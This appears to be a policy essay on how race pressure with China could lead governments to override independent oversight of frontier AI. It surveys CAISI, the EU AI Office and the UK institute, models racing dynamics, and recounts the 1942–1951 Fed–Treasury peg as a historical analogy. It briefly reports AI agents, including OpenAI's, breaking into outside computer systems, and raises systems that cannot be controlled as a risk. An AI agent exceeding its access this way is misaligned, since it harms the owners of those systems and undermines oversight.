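# Race pressure and national-security overrides of independent AI oversight

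## Independent overseers and how a government overrides them

An independent overseer is a public body, or a body given public powers, that can examine, restrict or publicly judge an activity without taking instructions from the current government. The central bank is the standard example. Nuclear safety regulators and the inspectors who oversee intelligence services are also independent overseers, though their powers differ widely.

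Governments set up independent overseers in calm times and tend to regret them in war, rearmament or an emergency, when a refusal from an official they cannot instruct does more to hinder their plans. An override is any act by which a government makes an independent overseer's judgement ineffective, with or without changing the law. One common motive is race pressure, the pressure to lower safeguards because people believe that a rival gains from any delay. That pressure now affects frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whose development officials in Washington increasingly discuss as a contest with China.

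### Independence on paper and in conduct

Legal independence is independence written into a statute, constitution or treaty. For a central bank, it usually rests on three provisions. The governor serves a fixed term, which the government can end early only for stated reasons such as serious misconduct (for-cause protection). Ministers may not instruct the bank on matters such as interest rates. The bank may not create money to pay for government spending (monetary financing). This last ban matters a lot because a government that could make the bank buy its debt could fund its spending without dismissing the governor.

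Actual independence is how independently a body behaves, for example whether it refuses government requests. A central bank with an excellent statute can still never refuse the government anything, while one with a weak statute can have a governor whom no finance minister dares to oppose.

Researchers measure a central bank's legal independence by scoring its statutes. The best-known index, published by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti in 1992, scores sixteen provisions from 0 to 1. A governor's term of more than eight years scores 1, while a term under four years or at the appointer's discretion scores 0. A provision that lets the executive dismiss the governor unconditionally also scores 0. Limits on lending to the government carry half of the total weight.

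Indices of this kind make it possible to count reforms. *Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation* (Baumann, Schomaker and Rossi, 2021) cites a tally by the political scientist Ana Carolina Garriga of 266 reforms to the statutory independence of central banks between 1985 and 2012, of which 77% strengthened it. Australia weakened its central bank's statutory independence. Until 2002 the governor-general appointed the head and board members of the Reserve Bank of Australia, and board members served exactly five years. The amended law gave these appointments to the treasurer, who could set board members' terms at any length up to five years. The bank's score fell, but it is less clear that its behaviour changed, since an Australian governor-general ordinarily acts on ministers' advice anyway. Legal indices have this weakness because they measure the text of the law rather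 than how it works in practice.

The usual measure of actual independence is the turnover rate of central bank governors, the average number of times a year the post changes hands. A rate above 0.25 means that the typical governor lasts less than four years, which is shorter than one electoral term in many countries. Cukierman and his colleagues found a rate of 0.93 for Argentina between 1950 and 1989, or nearly a new governor every year. Turnover tends to be higher in less stable political systems, according to work that Baumann and colleagues review.

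Governor turnover can also mislead as a measure of central bank independence. A governor who always does what the treasury wants may keep the job for decades, and the measure will count those decades as independence. Neither method detects a bank that simply goes along with the government, so that requires looking at individual cases to see what the government requested and how the bank responded.

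### The forms an override takes

The least visible form of override is accommodation, in which the overseer keeps all its powers but gives the government what it wants, either because its leaders accept that the country's safety requires it or because they expect something worse if they refuse. A government with a legislative majority can instead rewrite the overseer's charter, changing its tasks, appointments or budget so that the unwelcome judgement is no longer within its remit. A government can also keep the institution but dismiss the official in charge, whose successor will know the reason for the dismissal.

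Other forms of override bypass the overseer. Under a rival approval route, a second authority, often a military one, can approve what the regulator would examine or refuse. Officials can also withhold information, typically by classifying it, so that the overseer cannot judge the activity. An exemption clause lets an official suspend a rule by finding that national security requires it. Where the original law has no such clause, an emergency order has much the same effect.

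Newspapers report a dismissal the next morning, but accommodation and withheld information can go on for years before anyone outside the two institutions has evidence of them.

### Who oversees frontier AI in the United States

The closest thing Washington has to an AI overseer is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a model-testing office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though the older name is still more familiar. The change complies with President Trump's order that federal officials write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

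CAISI has no power to compel developers. It tests models they agree to submit, under agreements such as those it signed on 5 May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Frontier AI National Security Testing Agreements* (2026). The Commerce Department created the office in 2023 without an act of Congress, and no statute fixes the director's term or limits the grounds for dismissal.

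The past year shows how little influence the CAISI director has. In April 2026 one director lost the job within days of getting it. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). In November the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación. Two former officials told the AP, on condition of anonymity, that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

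Nobody has established why publication stopped. Members of Congress began asking in August, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. Some observers see an advantage in the new arrangement, since an office close to the president might get more attention and a budget above its current $10 million a year. They may be right about the money, but CAISI's director would score zero on the two items of the 1992 index that cover a governor's term and dismissal, and being closer to the White House would not raise those scores.

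Meanwhile, other agencies have taken the lead on examining models before release. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, assigns its section on frontier models to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (the Pentagon's signals-intelligence service) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) explains that the order provides for a classified benchmarking process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The scheme is voluntary, so developers can decline to take part without breaking the law. It is also hard for outsiders to inspect. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, advocacy groups objected to the framework's confidentiality and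 asked Trump to publish it.

Then came the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists the four layers that the single page contains:

- internal controls that monitor models in training and in use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity
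- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes them
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports of both

The Accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding" (MeriTalk, 2026). Its text on legislation is limited to a suggestion that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time".

On 3 December, officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have a board committee meet by the same date.

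These are real steps, and an auditor with good access might find things that government testers would not. But under the Accord the company chooses and pays the auditor, and the government has no stated penalty for a company that misses a date. Such an auditor is neither a public body nor publicly empowered. The Associated Press similarly noted that companies can limit the access of the independent evaluation firms some AI executives have been promoting, and can disregard their findings.

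The third American institution is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, according to the Hindustan Times. The Force answers to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its report is due within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027.

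The Force's powers are uncertain because the White House has not officially described them. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* and *Politico* obtained a copy of the charter, and UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* relays its contents via Deutsche Welle. The report is to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the consequences of too much regulation. The Force may consider legally requiring AI laboratories to notify the government of security breaches. Clayton has publicly taken up that idea, saying that Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat".

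The Force has no statutory authority for now, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, and it cannot order a company to do anything. It is also not an independent overseer, since its chair and vice chairs are serving administration officials who report to the president. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, reads the choice of Clayton and Michael as a push to treat model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy. Toh is inferring this from the appointments, but the June order, with its classified tests, points the same way.

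Some American authorities can compel AI developers to act. Federal regulators and state attorneys general are investigating alleged harms from AI, and several states now require developers to file transparency plans and report critical incidents. The Justice Department announced a task force on 5 November that, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), will pursue foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse American AI. None of these authorities is a standing federal body that can examine a frontier model and delay its release.

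### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU AI Office has the strongest formal powers of these institutions. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and carries out the Commission's duties under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The Act lets the Commission demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

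All of these powers belong to the Commission, which set up the Office by its own decision in January 2024, appoints its director and can move the director to another post. No statute protects the Office from the Commission. The Commission itself has some protection from governments, because the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any of them. A national government that wants an investigation dropped therefore has to persuade the Commission. But if the Commission itself came to worry about Europe's place in the AI race, it could end the investigation by instructing its own staff.

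The UK AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has money and technical standing but no legal powers. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose leadership appoints its head and can replace them. No act of Parliament establishes the institute, and it cannot demand a model from anyone, so it tests developers' systems by agreement. Microsoft, for instance, signed parallel agreements with the institute and CAISI on the same day, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. The institute's annual budget is about eight times CAISI's, according to the Associated Press, which would make it roughly $80 million. That money buys expertise, which makes companies willing to listen, but a minister can still close the institute or give it a different job.

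### A question of design and forecast

None of these bodies has statutory independence. The AI Office has compulsory powers behind it but is not independent of the institution that holds them. The other bodies have neither compulsory powers nor independence. Strictly speaking, a government cannot yet override an independent overseer of frontier AI, because none exists. At CAISI, a director was gone within days and the lead on frontier models was assigned elsewhere. This looks a lot like dismissal and a rival approval route, but it did not require breaching any protection.

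This limits what anyone can learn from AI policy itself. Evidence on whether legal protection survives a security contest has to come from bodies that had some, such as central banks and nuclear regulators, and the analogy from them to AI can fail. It also splits the problem into design and forecasting. The design question is which protections a legislature would have to write for an AI overseer, given how governments have defeated earlier protections. The forecasting question is whether a government that believes it is in a race would pass such a law, and then obey it when the overseer said no.

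The choice may come soon. Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that includes independent third-party evaluation, and the Force's recommendations are due within weeks. Clayton has said that he expects AI governance to grow out of dialogue, and has pointed to the risk-management models of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Reserve. Since the Supreme Court's removal rulings of 2026, however, the president can dismiss SEC commissioners at will but not Federal Reserve governors.

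## The race with China as an argument against AI oversight

American officials who resist an AI regulator rarely claim that the technology is harmless. Their usual argument is that the United States is in a race with China and cannot afford the delay. It has four steps:

1. Whichever country leads in AI will have a large, perhaps decisive, security advantage.
2. The American lead is short enough to lose.
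3. Oversight takes time, so it slows American developers down.
4. Oversight therefore costs the United States security.

The first three steps show only that oversight does some harm. To reject oversight, an official must also believe that this harm exceeds the harm an overseer would prevent. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). As he describes it, those who hold it think each month gained is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. Few officials say this outright, but a government that sets aside an overseer's judgement without examining the risk in question is acting as if it were true.

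### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster, which every team values at 0.

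A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI "nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Taken literally, his statement implies that American enmity is about 1.

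Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety level is Δ/e, capped at 1, where Δ is its capability lead over the second team.

An example with two teams shows why. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8, the follower has 0.6, and enmity is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0.3. The follower will cut its own safety to just under 0.3 to beat that score, because it prefers a nearly 30% chance of success to a rival's victory, which it values at zero. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.2. The follower could then win only by dropping every precaution, which guarantees a disaster, so it has nothing to gain. The leader wins, with an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the leader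 could keep its safety at 0.4, and the chance of disaster would be 60%.

These figures are for one pair of capabilities. The formulas in the paper also give the average over all the pairs that two teams might draw. If teams know nobody's capability, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en). If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1). In both cases safety stops at 1. With μ = 1, meaning that a team can make up even the largest capability gap by abandoning all precautions, the chance of disaster for two teams is:

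| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that cannot see a close rival has no reason to cut corners to stay ahead of it. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams at enmity 1 and no information, it rises from 50% to 80%. The risk falls as μ rises, because cutting corners then gains a team relatively little.

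The paper does not include a regulator, but one can be added to the example. Suppose an American overseer holds the leader to a safety level of 0.5 and nobody restrains the Chinese follower. The follower then wins with a safety level just under 0.3. The chance of disaster falls from 80% to about 70%, but an American government with an enmity of 1 counts a Chinese win as a total loss, so it has good reason to remove the overseer. If the 0.5 minimum applies to both teams, the leader still wins and the chance of disaster is 50%.

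This gives the race argument real force. The leader in the model already keeps as much safety as it can without losing, so any rule that binds only the leader and demands more safety would make it lose the race. That changes when there are several American teams. Suppose two American laboratories have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.75, a Chinese one has 0.6, and enmity is 1 between all the teams. Without a regulator, the leader is only 0.05 ahead of its nearest rival, so it keeps a safety level of 0.05. An overseer could require 0.2 of both American laboratories without letting China win. A national regulator can therefore stop American companies from racing each other even if it can do nothing about China.

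These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes a single winner and that every precaution slows development. Some real precautions slow it very little, and some, such as securing a model against theft, protect the lead.

### The argument in official use

The administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. Companies had encouraged this view of AI as a race. Abiri notes that in comments submitted for the plan that March, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote of a global competition that policy decisions would settle. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Its supporters said the country would otherwise lose to China, but the moratorium did not become law.

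The argument also affected the safety commitments of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In February 2026 the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. This is close to the Δ/e rule, in which a developer's lead determines how cautious it can be.

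President Trump made the argument repeatedly in September 2026. When a reporter asked him on 13 September, during a trip to Ireland, whether the industry should slow down or be regulated, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that some regulation was needed, but gave no details and blamed "negative forces" for the warnings about AI. On 29 September he said there would be a winner and a loser and probably no second place, according to Mint's *Trump's AI game plan*. He also argued that the Justice Department and the FBI already provide regulation, and that companies should regulate themselves.

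Jay Clayton, the chair of the Super Intelligence Force, told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. Later in October, he called winning the race "a national security prerogative" after prosecutors charged a Saudi engineer at OpenAI with hiding a recording device in a company meeting room (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage*). Clayton does not dismiss oversight altogether. According to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*, he also said that the country must "lead responsibly", and the Force has set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

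By November Trump's tone had softened. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said he was open to "reasonable" rules as long as they did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*. A regulator can answer this objection about money much more easily, because it can at least publish an estimate of what a rule would cost investors.

Officials disagree about whether China is catching up. *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks worry that China is eroding the American lead. Trump says that the United States is "leading by a lot". If he is right, the country has time to test its models, and the case against oversight is weaker.

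### How far behind China is

Abiri's main evidence on this is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. The figures come from Stanford's AI Index for 2025, which compared each country's best model on a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers.

The gap fell quickly, which is good evidence that Chinese developers can catch up with a published level of performance. But a two per cent gap in leaderboard scores does not correspond to any particular number of months, so it does not measure how long Chinese developers take to catch up. Votes on chat answers are also weak evidence of whether a model can break into a computer network. The comparison ended in early 2025, so it is a poor guide to the gap now. It also includes only models that developers have made available, which matters more when American companies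 hold models back. OpenAI did so in September 2026, when it delayed its latest model over its researchers' safety concerns, according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

Bessent said in November, however, that China was trying to build its own chip supply and was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He has an interest in showing that American export controls work, and he offered no measurement. Still, China could be close behind in models and far behind in chips, because a country can match last year's models with fewer chips and still struggle to train next year's, or to run enough copies of them for a large military or industrial operation.

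Even a perfect estimate of the lag would not settle the argument, because the lag has to be compared with the delay that oversight causes. A month of testing before release would use up a third of a three-month lead but less than 3% of a three-year one. It also matters whether the delay accumulates. If developers train the next model while the current one is being tested, a month of testing per model sets the country back by only one month in total. If every stage has to wait for approval, the delays add up.

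It matters to an independent overseer who makes the estimate. Clayton heads the intelligence services, which have the best access to secret information about Chinese progress, and he chairs the body that is due to recommend how far Washington should regulate AI. An overseer that wanted to argue there was time for a test would have to challenge an assessment whose evidence it might not be allowed to see.

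### What a delay could cost

There is a good case that the race is real and that losing time in it is dangerous. Chinese developers and advisers do not intend to slow down. At a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development comes before everything else, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish report *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. The Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

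A lead of even a few months could matter most in cybersecurity. The side with the better model can find weaknesses in American software first, which gives defenders time to repair them or attackers a chance to exploit them. Bessent makes a version of this argument when he calls Chinese models dangerous and says the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. An overseer that kept a stronger model from the people who defend power grids and water systems could therefore do real harm.

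Some of the evidence officials use for this case supports oversight instead. Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from the Chinese models, but Anthropic reported in September that the Iranian regime had used its models to track and target American navy ships. It also found that a Chinese-linked operation had used Claude to track Uyghurs who had joined the Syrian army and try to recruit them as spies, according to Frudd. These adversaries were using an American product, and a stronger American model without good controls on its users would have given them a stronger tool.

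Clayton cited the recording device at OpenAI as proof of how far others will go to catch up, although he did not say that a foreign state was behind it. A rule requiring laboratories to secure their offices and models would take some time to follow, but it would also make the lead harder to steal.

The cyber argument supports giving defenders early access to new models much more strongly than it supports releasing the models to everyone sooner. An overseer could delay a public release while approved defenders used the model, although whoever decided which defenders qualified would have considerable power over the overseer's work.

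### Where the critics disagree

Critics of the race argument dispute different steps, and some reject the first. Abiri cites Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI-Arms-Race Theory* and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* among the works that challenge the arms-race story and its assumption that one country's gain is the other's loss.

Abiri instead asks whether deregulation would bring security even if the race were real. He first argues that because AI is software, capabilities spread within months, so a country that gives up safety rules for speed makes a lasting sacrifice for a temporary advantage. This is persuasive if security depends on a country's long-run position, but less so if a short advantage at the right moment is enough, as it might be in a cyberattack. Rapid spread is also a problem for regulators, because a country that pauses alone will soon lose its place.

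His second objection is to the third step, that oversight slows developers down. He writes that companies find well-designed governance streamlines their work, and that legal uncertainty paralyses them more than clear rules do. Much of the research he cites on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. One review, by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. That is evidence against the claim that regulation always ruins an industry, but environmental rules are only partly comparable to AI oversight. A car maker can keep selling cars while it redesigns its engines to meet an emissions standard, whereas a laboratory that must wait for a test result cannot release the model in the meantime. Some delay is therefore certain, even if clear rules speed up other work.

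Abiri's third objection goes to the conclusion, and I find it the most convincing of the three.

He divides the harm from deregulation into three periods. In the near term, it leaves cyberattacks and mass disinformation unchecked. In the medium term, it allows the spread of models that could help small groups make biological weapons. In the long term, it pushes countries to deploy systems they cannot control. An American company that releases such a model first exposes the United States to the danger as well as China. The race argument leaves these harms out because it treats every danger as coming from a rival.

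Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that competition makes it hard for anyone to slow down alone. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, he proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him. The race model can explain both the essay and Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pledge to pause, because a company that expects to lose by pausing alone can still gain from a pause that binds its rivals.

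Beijing would have to join for that to work between countries, and the Hong Kong forum suggests which part it might accept. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted scientific evidence and market conditions to set the pace, rather than appeals from powerful people with interests at stake. He also suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reports. According to DonanımHaber, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University told the forum that AI systems had already begun to help improve themselves. The Chinese experts object to a slowdown, which a common safety minimum would not necessarily require.

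### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have begun to talk about shared risks. On 20 September 2026, Bessent's and Vice Premier He Lifeng's teams discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). At the Washington summit later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. They match closely, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI".

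Trump was lukewarm about it within days. "Why would I want to do anything?" he asked on 29 September, since the United States was leading. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in that lead gives him more freedom to approve talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The race model supports Chan's view, since a larger lead lets the leader put more into safety.

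The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If one country's AI agents accidentally broke into the other's infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents have broken into outside systems, the victim might take it for a deliberate attack. But the agreement leaves basic points open. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who would be at each end of the channel. The Chinese side appears to want more detail. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social-media account tied to China's state broadcaster, set out an agenda for November that included a shared system for grading risks. It also called for rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it does not.

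Bessent's stated aims were more modest. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the meeting included this. The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next session of the dialogue was set for 27 November.

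As that session approached, Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should discuss a more demanding subject, what developers must do before they release a system. A common requirement would do more than a hotline to weaken the race argument, because neither government could then claim that its own overseer was slowing it down relative to the other. It would also need someone in each country to check that developers comply, and to report honestly when a national champion does not. Chan considers a grand bargain or an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future, so for now an American overseer would have to answer the race argument without one.

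## War finance and the Federal Reserve, 1942 to 1951

In early 1942 the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, gave up control of monetary policy to help the Treasury pay for the Second World War. It regained control in March 1951, more than five years after the war ended. No statute required either change. In February 1951 a senator told the Fed that Congress had given the Treasury extra authority over the debt since the Banking Act of 1935. The Fed's general counsel searched for such a law and found none, according to the 14 February minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee (1951), which decides how many government securities the Fed buys and sells.

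### How the peg worked

A government bond pays a fixed sum each year, so its yield rises when its price falls. A long-term bond that pays $2.50 a year yields 2.5% to a buyer who pays $100. A buyer who pays $90 gets about 2.8%, before counting the gain when the government repays the full $100. To keep the yield from rising above 2.5%, a central bank must be ready to buy every bond that investors offer at $100.

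The Treasury wanted this because it was about to borrow enormous sums. Its debt grew from $58 billion at the end of 1941 to $276 billion at the end of 1945, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog. The Treasury and the Fed agreed on the long-term rate but not on the rate for Treasury bills, the government's three-month debt. According to *Yield Curve Control in the United States, 1942 to 1951* (2021), a Chicago Fed article, the Treasury wanted a bill rate of 0.25%, while the Fed preferred a flexible rate of 0.75% to 1%. They settled on 0.375%, and on 30 April 1942 the Fed began buying any bill that a bank offered at that rate. It capped yields on the longest bonds at 2.5% and set other caps in between, such as 2% for ten-year bonds. Officials announced the bill rate but not the other caps.

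Marriner Eccles, the Fed's chairman, preferred to pay for the war through higher taxes, along with wage and price controls. But he and his colleagues concluded that winning the war mattered most and that they could help most by keeping borrowing cheap, according to Romero in *The Treasury-Fed Accord*.

The caps removed the risk that a 2.5% bond would fall in price, so investors had little reason to hold a bill paying 0.375%. Banks still bought bills at first because they could turn them into cash at the Fed at any time. By mid-1943 the big New York banks had almost no spare reserves left to put into bills, and the Fed then took on most of them. Its total holdings of government securities rose from about $2 billion at the end of 1941 to about $24 billion at the end of 1945.

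The Fed paid for these securities with newly created bank reserves, which allowed banks to lend several times as much. The money supply therefore depended on how many securities the public chose to sell. Even if the Fed thought there was too much money, it could not buy fewer securities without letting yields rise and breaking its commitment.

Price controls hid much of the effect until after the war. Consumer prices rose 17.6% between June 1946 and June 1947 and another 9.5% the following year. Toma (1992), in *Interest Rate Controls*, doubts that the arrangement was inflationary in the long run. He argues that investors could see the 2.5% ceiling as a commitment to low inflation, and that the very low bill rate did no lasting harm because it applied only to three-month debt. His argument is more persuasive for the war years than for 1950, when the Fed was buying long-term bonds above face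 value while bank lending boomed.

### Why the commitment outlasted the war

Nobody had set a date or condition for ending the peg. Hetzel notes in *From WWII to the Treasury-Fed Accord* that the Fed enforced it for six years after the war. At first, most policymakers feared another depression more than inflation. President Harry Truman and his Treasury secretary, John Snyder, also wanted to protect people who had bought war bonds. Truman remembered that small savers had lost money after the First World War, when Liberty Bonds lost much of their market value.

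That comparison was weak, as the Fed's committee later told him. Most small savers now held savings bonds, which the Treasury redeemed at fixed values regardless of the market. Banks, other institutions and experienced investors held most of the bonds whose price could fall.

The Treasury also had a budgetary reason to keep interest rates low. By February 1951 the government owed $257 billion, $155 billion of it in marketable securities, and paid $5.8 billion a year in interest. A rise of one percentage point in the rate on the marketable debt would eventually have cost about $1.5 billion a year, or a quarter of the existing interest bill.

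Private lenders had come to depend on the peg as well. The Veterans Administration capped interest at 4% on the home loans it guaranteed, a dependable 1.5 points above the yield on long-term government bonds. Mortgage companies built their business on that gap. Insurers financed home loans by selling bonds, often to the Fed, at a price they could count on. After the peg ended, home loans were scarce for much of the summer of 1951.

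The Treasury could also pressure the Fed not to raise rates by announcing the terms of new borrowing early. Allan Sproul, president of the New York Fed and vice chairman of the Federal Open Market Committee, described this practice to Snyder in February 1951, according to the committee's minutes for 6 to 8 February (Federal Open Market Committee, 1951). Fed officials would recommend terms, and Snyder would listen, say little, and then announce quite different ones, often long before he needed the money. Once investors had heard the terms, any move by the Fed to raise rates risked making the government's sale fail.

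Eccles also blamed himself, telling the committee that he should have taken a stronger stand in 1946 and 1947, when the war was over and the budget was in surplus. Truman did not reappoint him as chairman in 1948, but Eccles kept his seat on the Fed's board.

### The break, from Korea to the Accord

The United States entered the Korean War in June 1950. Households and businesses rushed to buy goods before shortages or controls arrived, and banks lent them much of the money. On 18 August the Fed told Treasury Secretary Snyder that it would tighten credit. He took this as an ultimatum, and Treasury opposition largely prevented the policy from working. By February 1951 consumer prices were rising at an annualised rate of 21%.

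The Fed's purchases were mainly fuelling civilian demand, not paying for the new war, although the Treasury defended the policy on grounds of national defence. Eccles pointed out that the Fed had bought $3.5 billion of government securities since May 1950, while the government was running a budget surplus. Investors were selling bonds to the Fed and using the money for private lending and spending.

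On 17 January 1951 Thomas McCabe, Eccles's successor as chairman, met Truman and Snyder. The next day Snyder announced in a New York speech that the Treasury would keep long-term borrowing at 2.5%, and used McCabe's name in support. McCabe had not known about the speech and had no power to bind the committee.

Truman then invited the whole committee to the White House on 31 January, which Sproul called unprecedented. The president spoke in general terms, praising the Fed's work, talking about Liberty Bonds and saying he did not want to discuss the details of Treasury financing. That afternoon the committee asked one of its members, Rudolph Evans, to write a memorandum of the conversation.

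On 1 February the White House announced that the Fed had "pledged its support" for stable government securities "as long as the emergency lasts". A Treasury spokesman said this meant holding prices at their present levels. Truman also wrote to thank McCabe for such an assurance, which the committee had never given. McCabe planned to ask the president to withdraw the letter, but the White House published it on 2 February before he could.

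Eccles then gave Evans's memorandum to the press without consulting anyone. He later said he had wanted to take all the responsibility himself. The *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* published the Fed's account, according to Marketplace's *How a divorce between the Treasury and Fed helped build the modern* (2022).

When the committee met on 6 February, Sproul said he resented leaks of its private votes but was glad Eccles had released the memorandum, because Truman's letter had misrepresented the earlier meeting. McCabe asked whether the president could direct the Fed under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gave him emergency economic powers. The general counsel said the act's wording did not suggest that he could. The committee then voted 11 to 1 to reply to Truman that he had not asked them to commit themselves "to continue on this dangerous road", and that continuing would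 be inconsistent with their responsibility to Congress. On 8 February, the morning after the White House received the letter, Truman told reporters that he understood a majority of the board agreed with him.

Two days later Snyder, who was about to enter hospital for an eye operation, asked for a delay. Three senators, Burnet Maybank, Willis Robertson and Joseph O'Mahoney, telephoned McCabe to support the request and urge him to withdraw the letter. O'Mahoney then wrote to McCabe that the Soviet leaders expected capitalism to wreck itself through economic disunity, so the Fed and the Treasury must not be in conflict. In his reply, McCabe used the same threat to argue the opposite, quoting John Maynard Keynes's report that Lenin considered debasing the currency the best way to destroy capitalism. The committee's executive members refused to withdraw the letter or to promise a delay.

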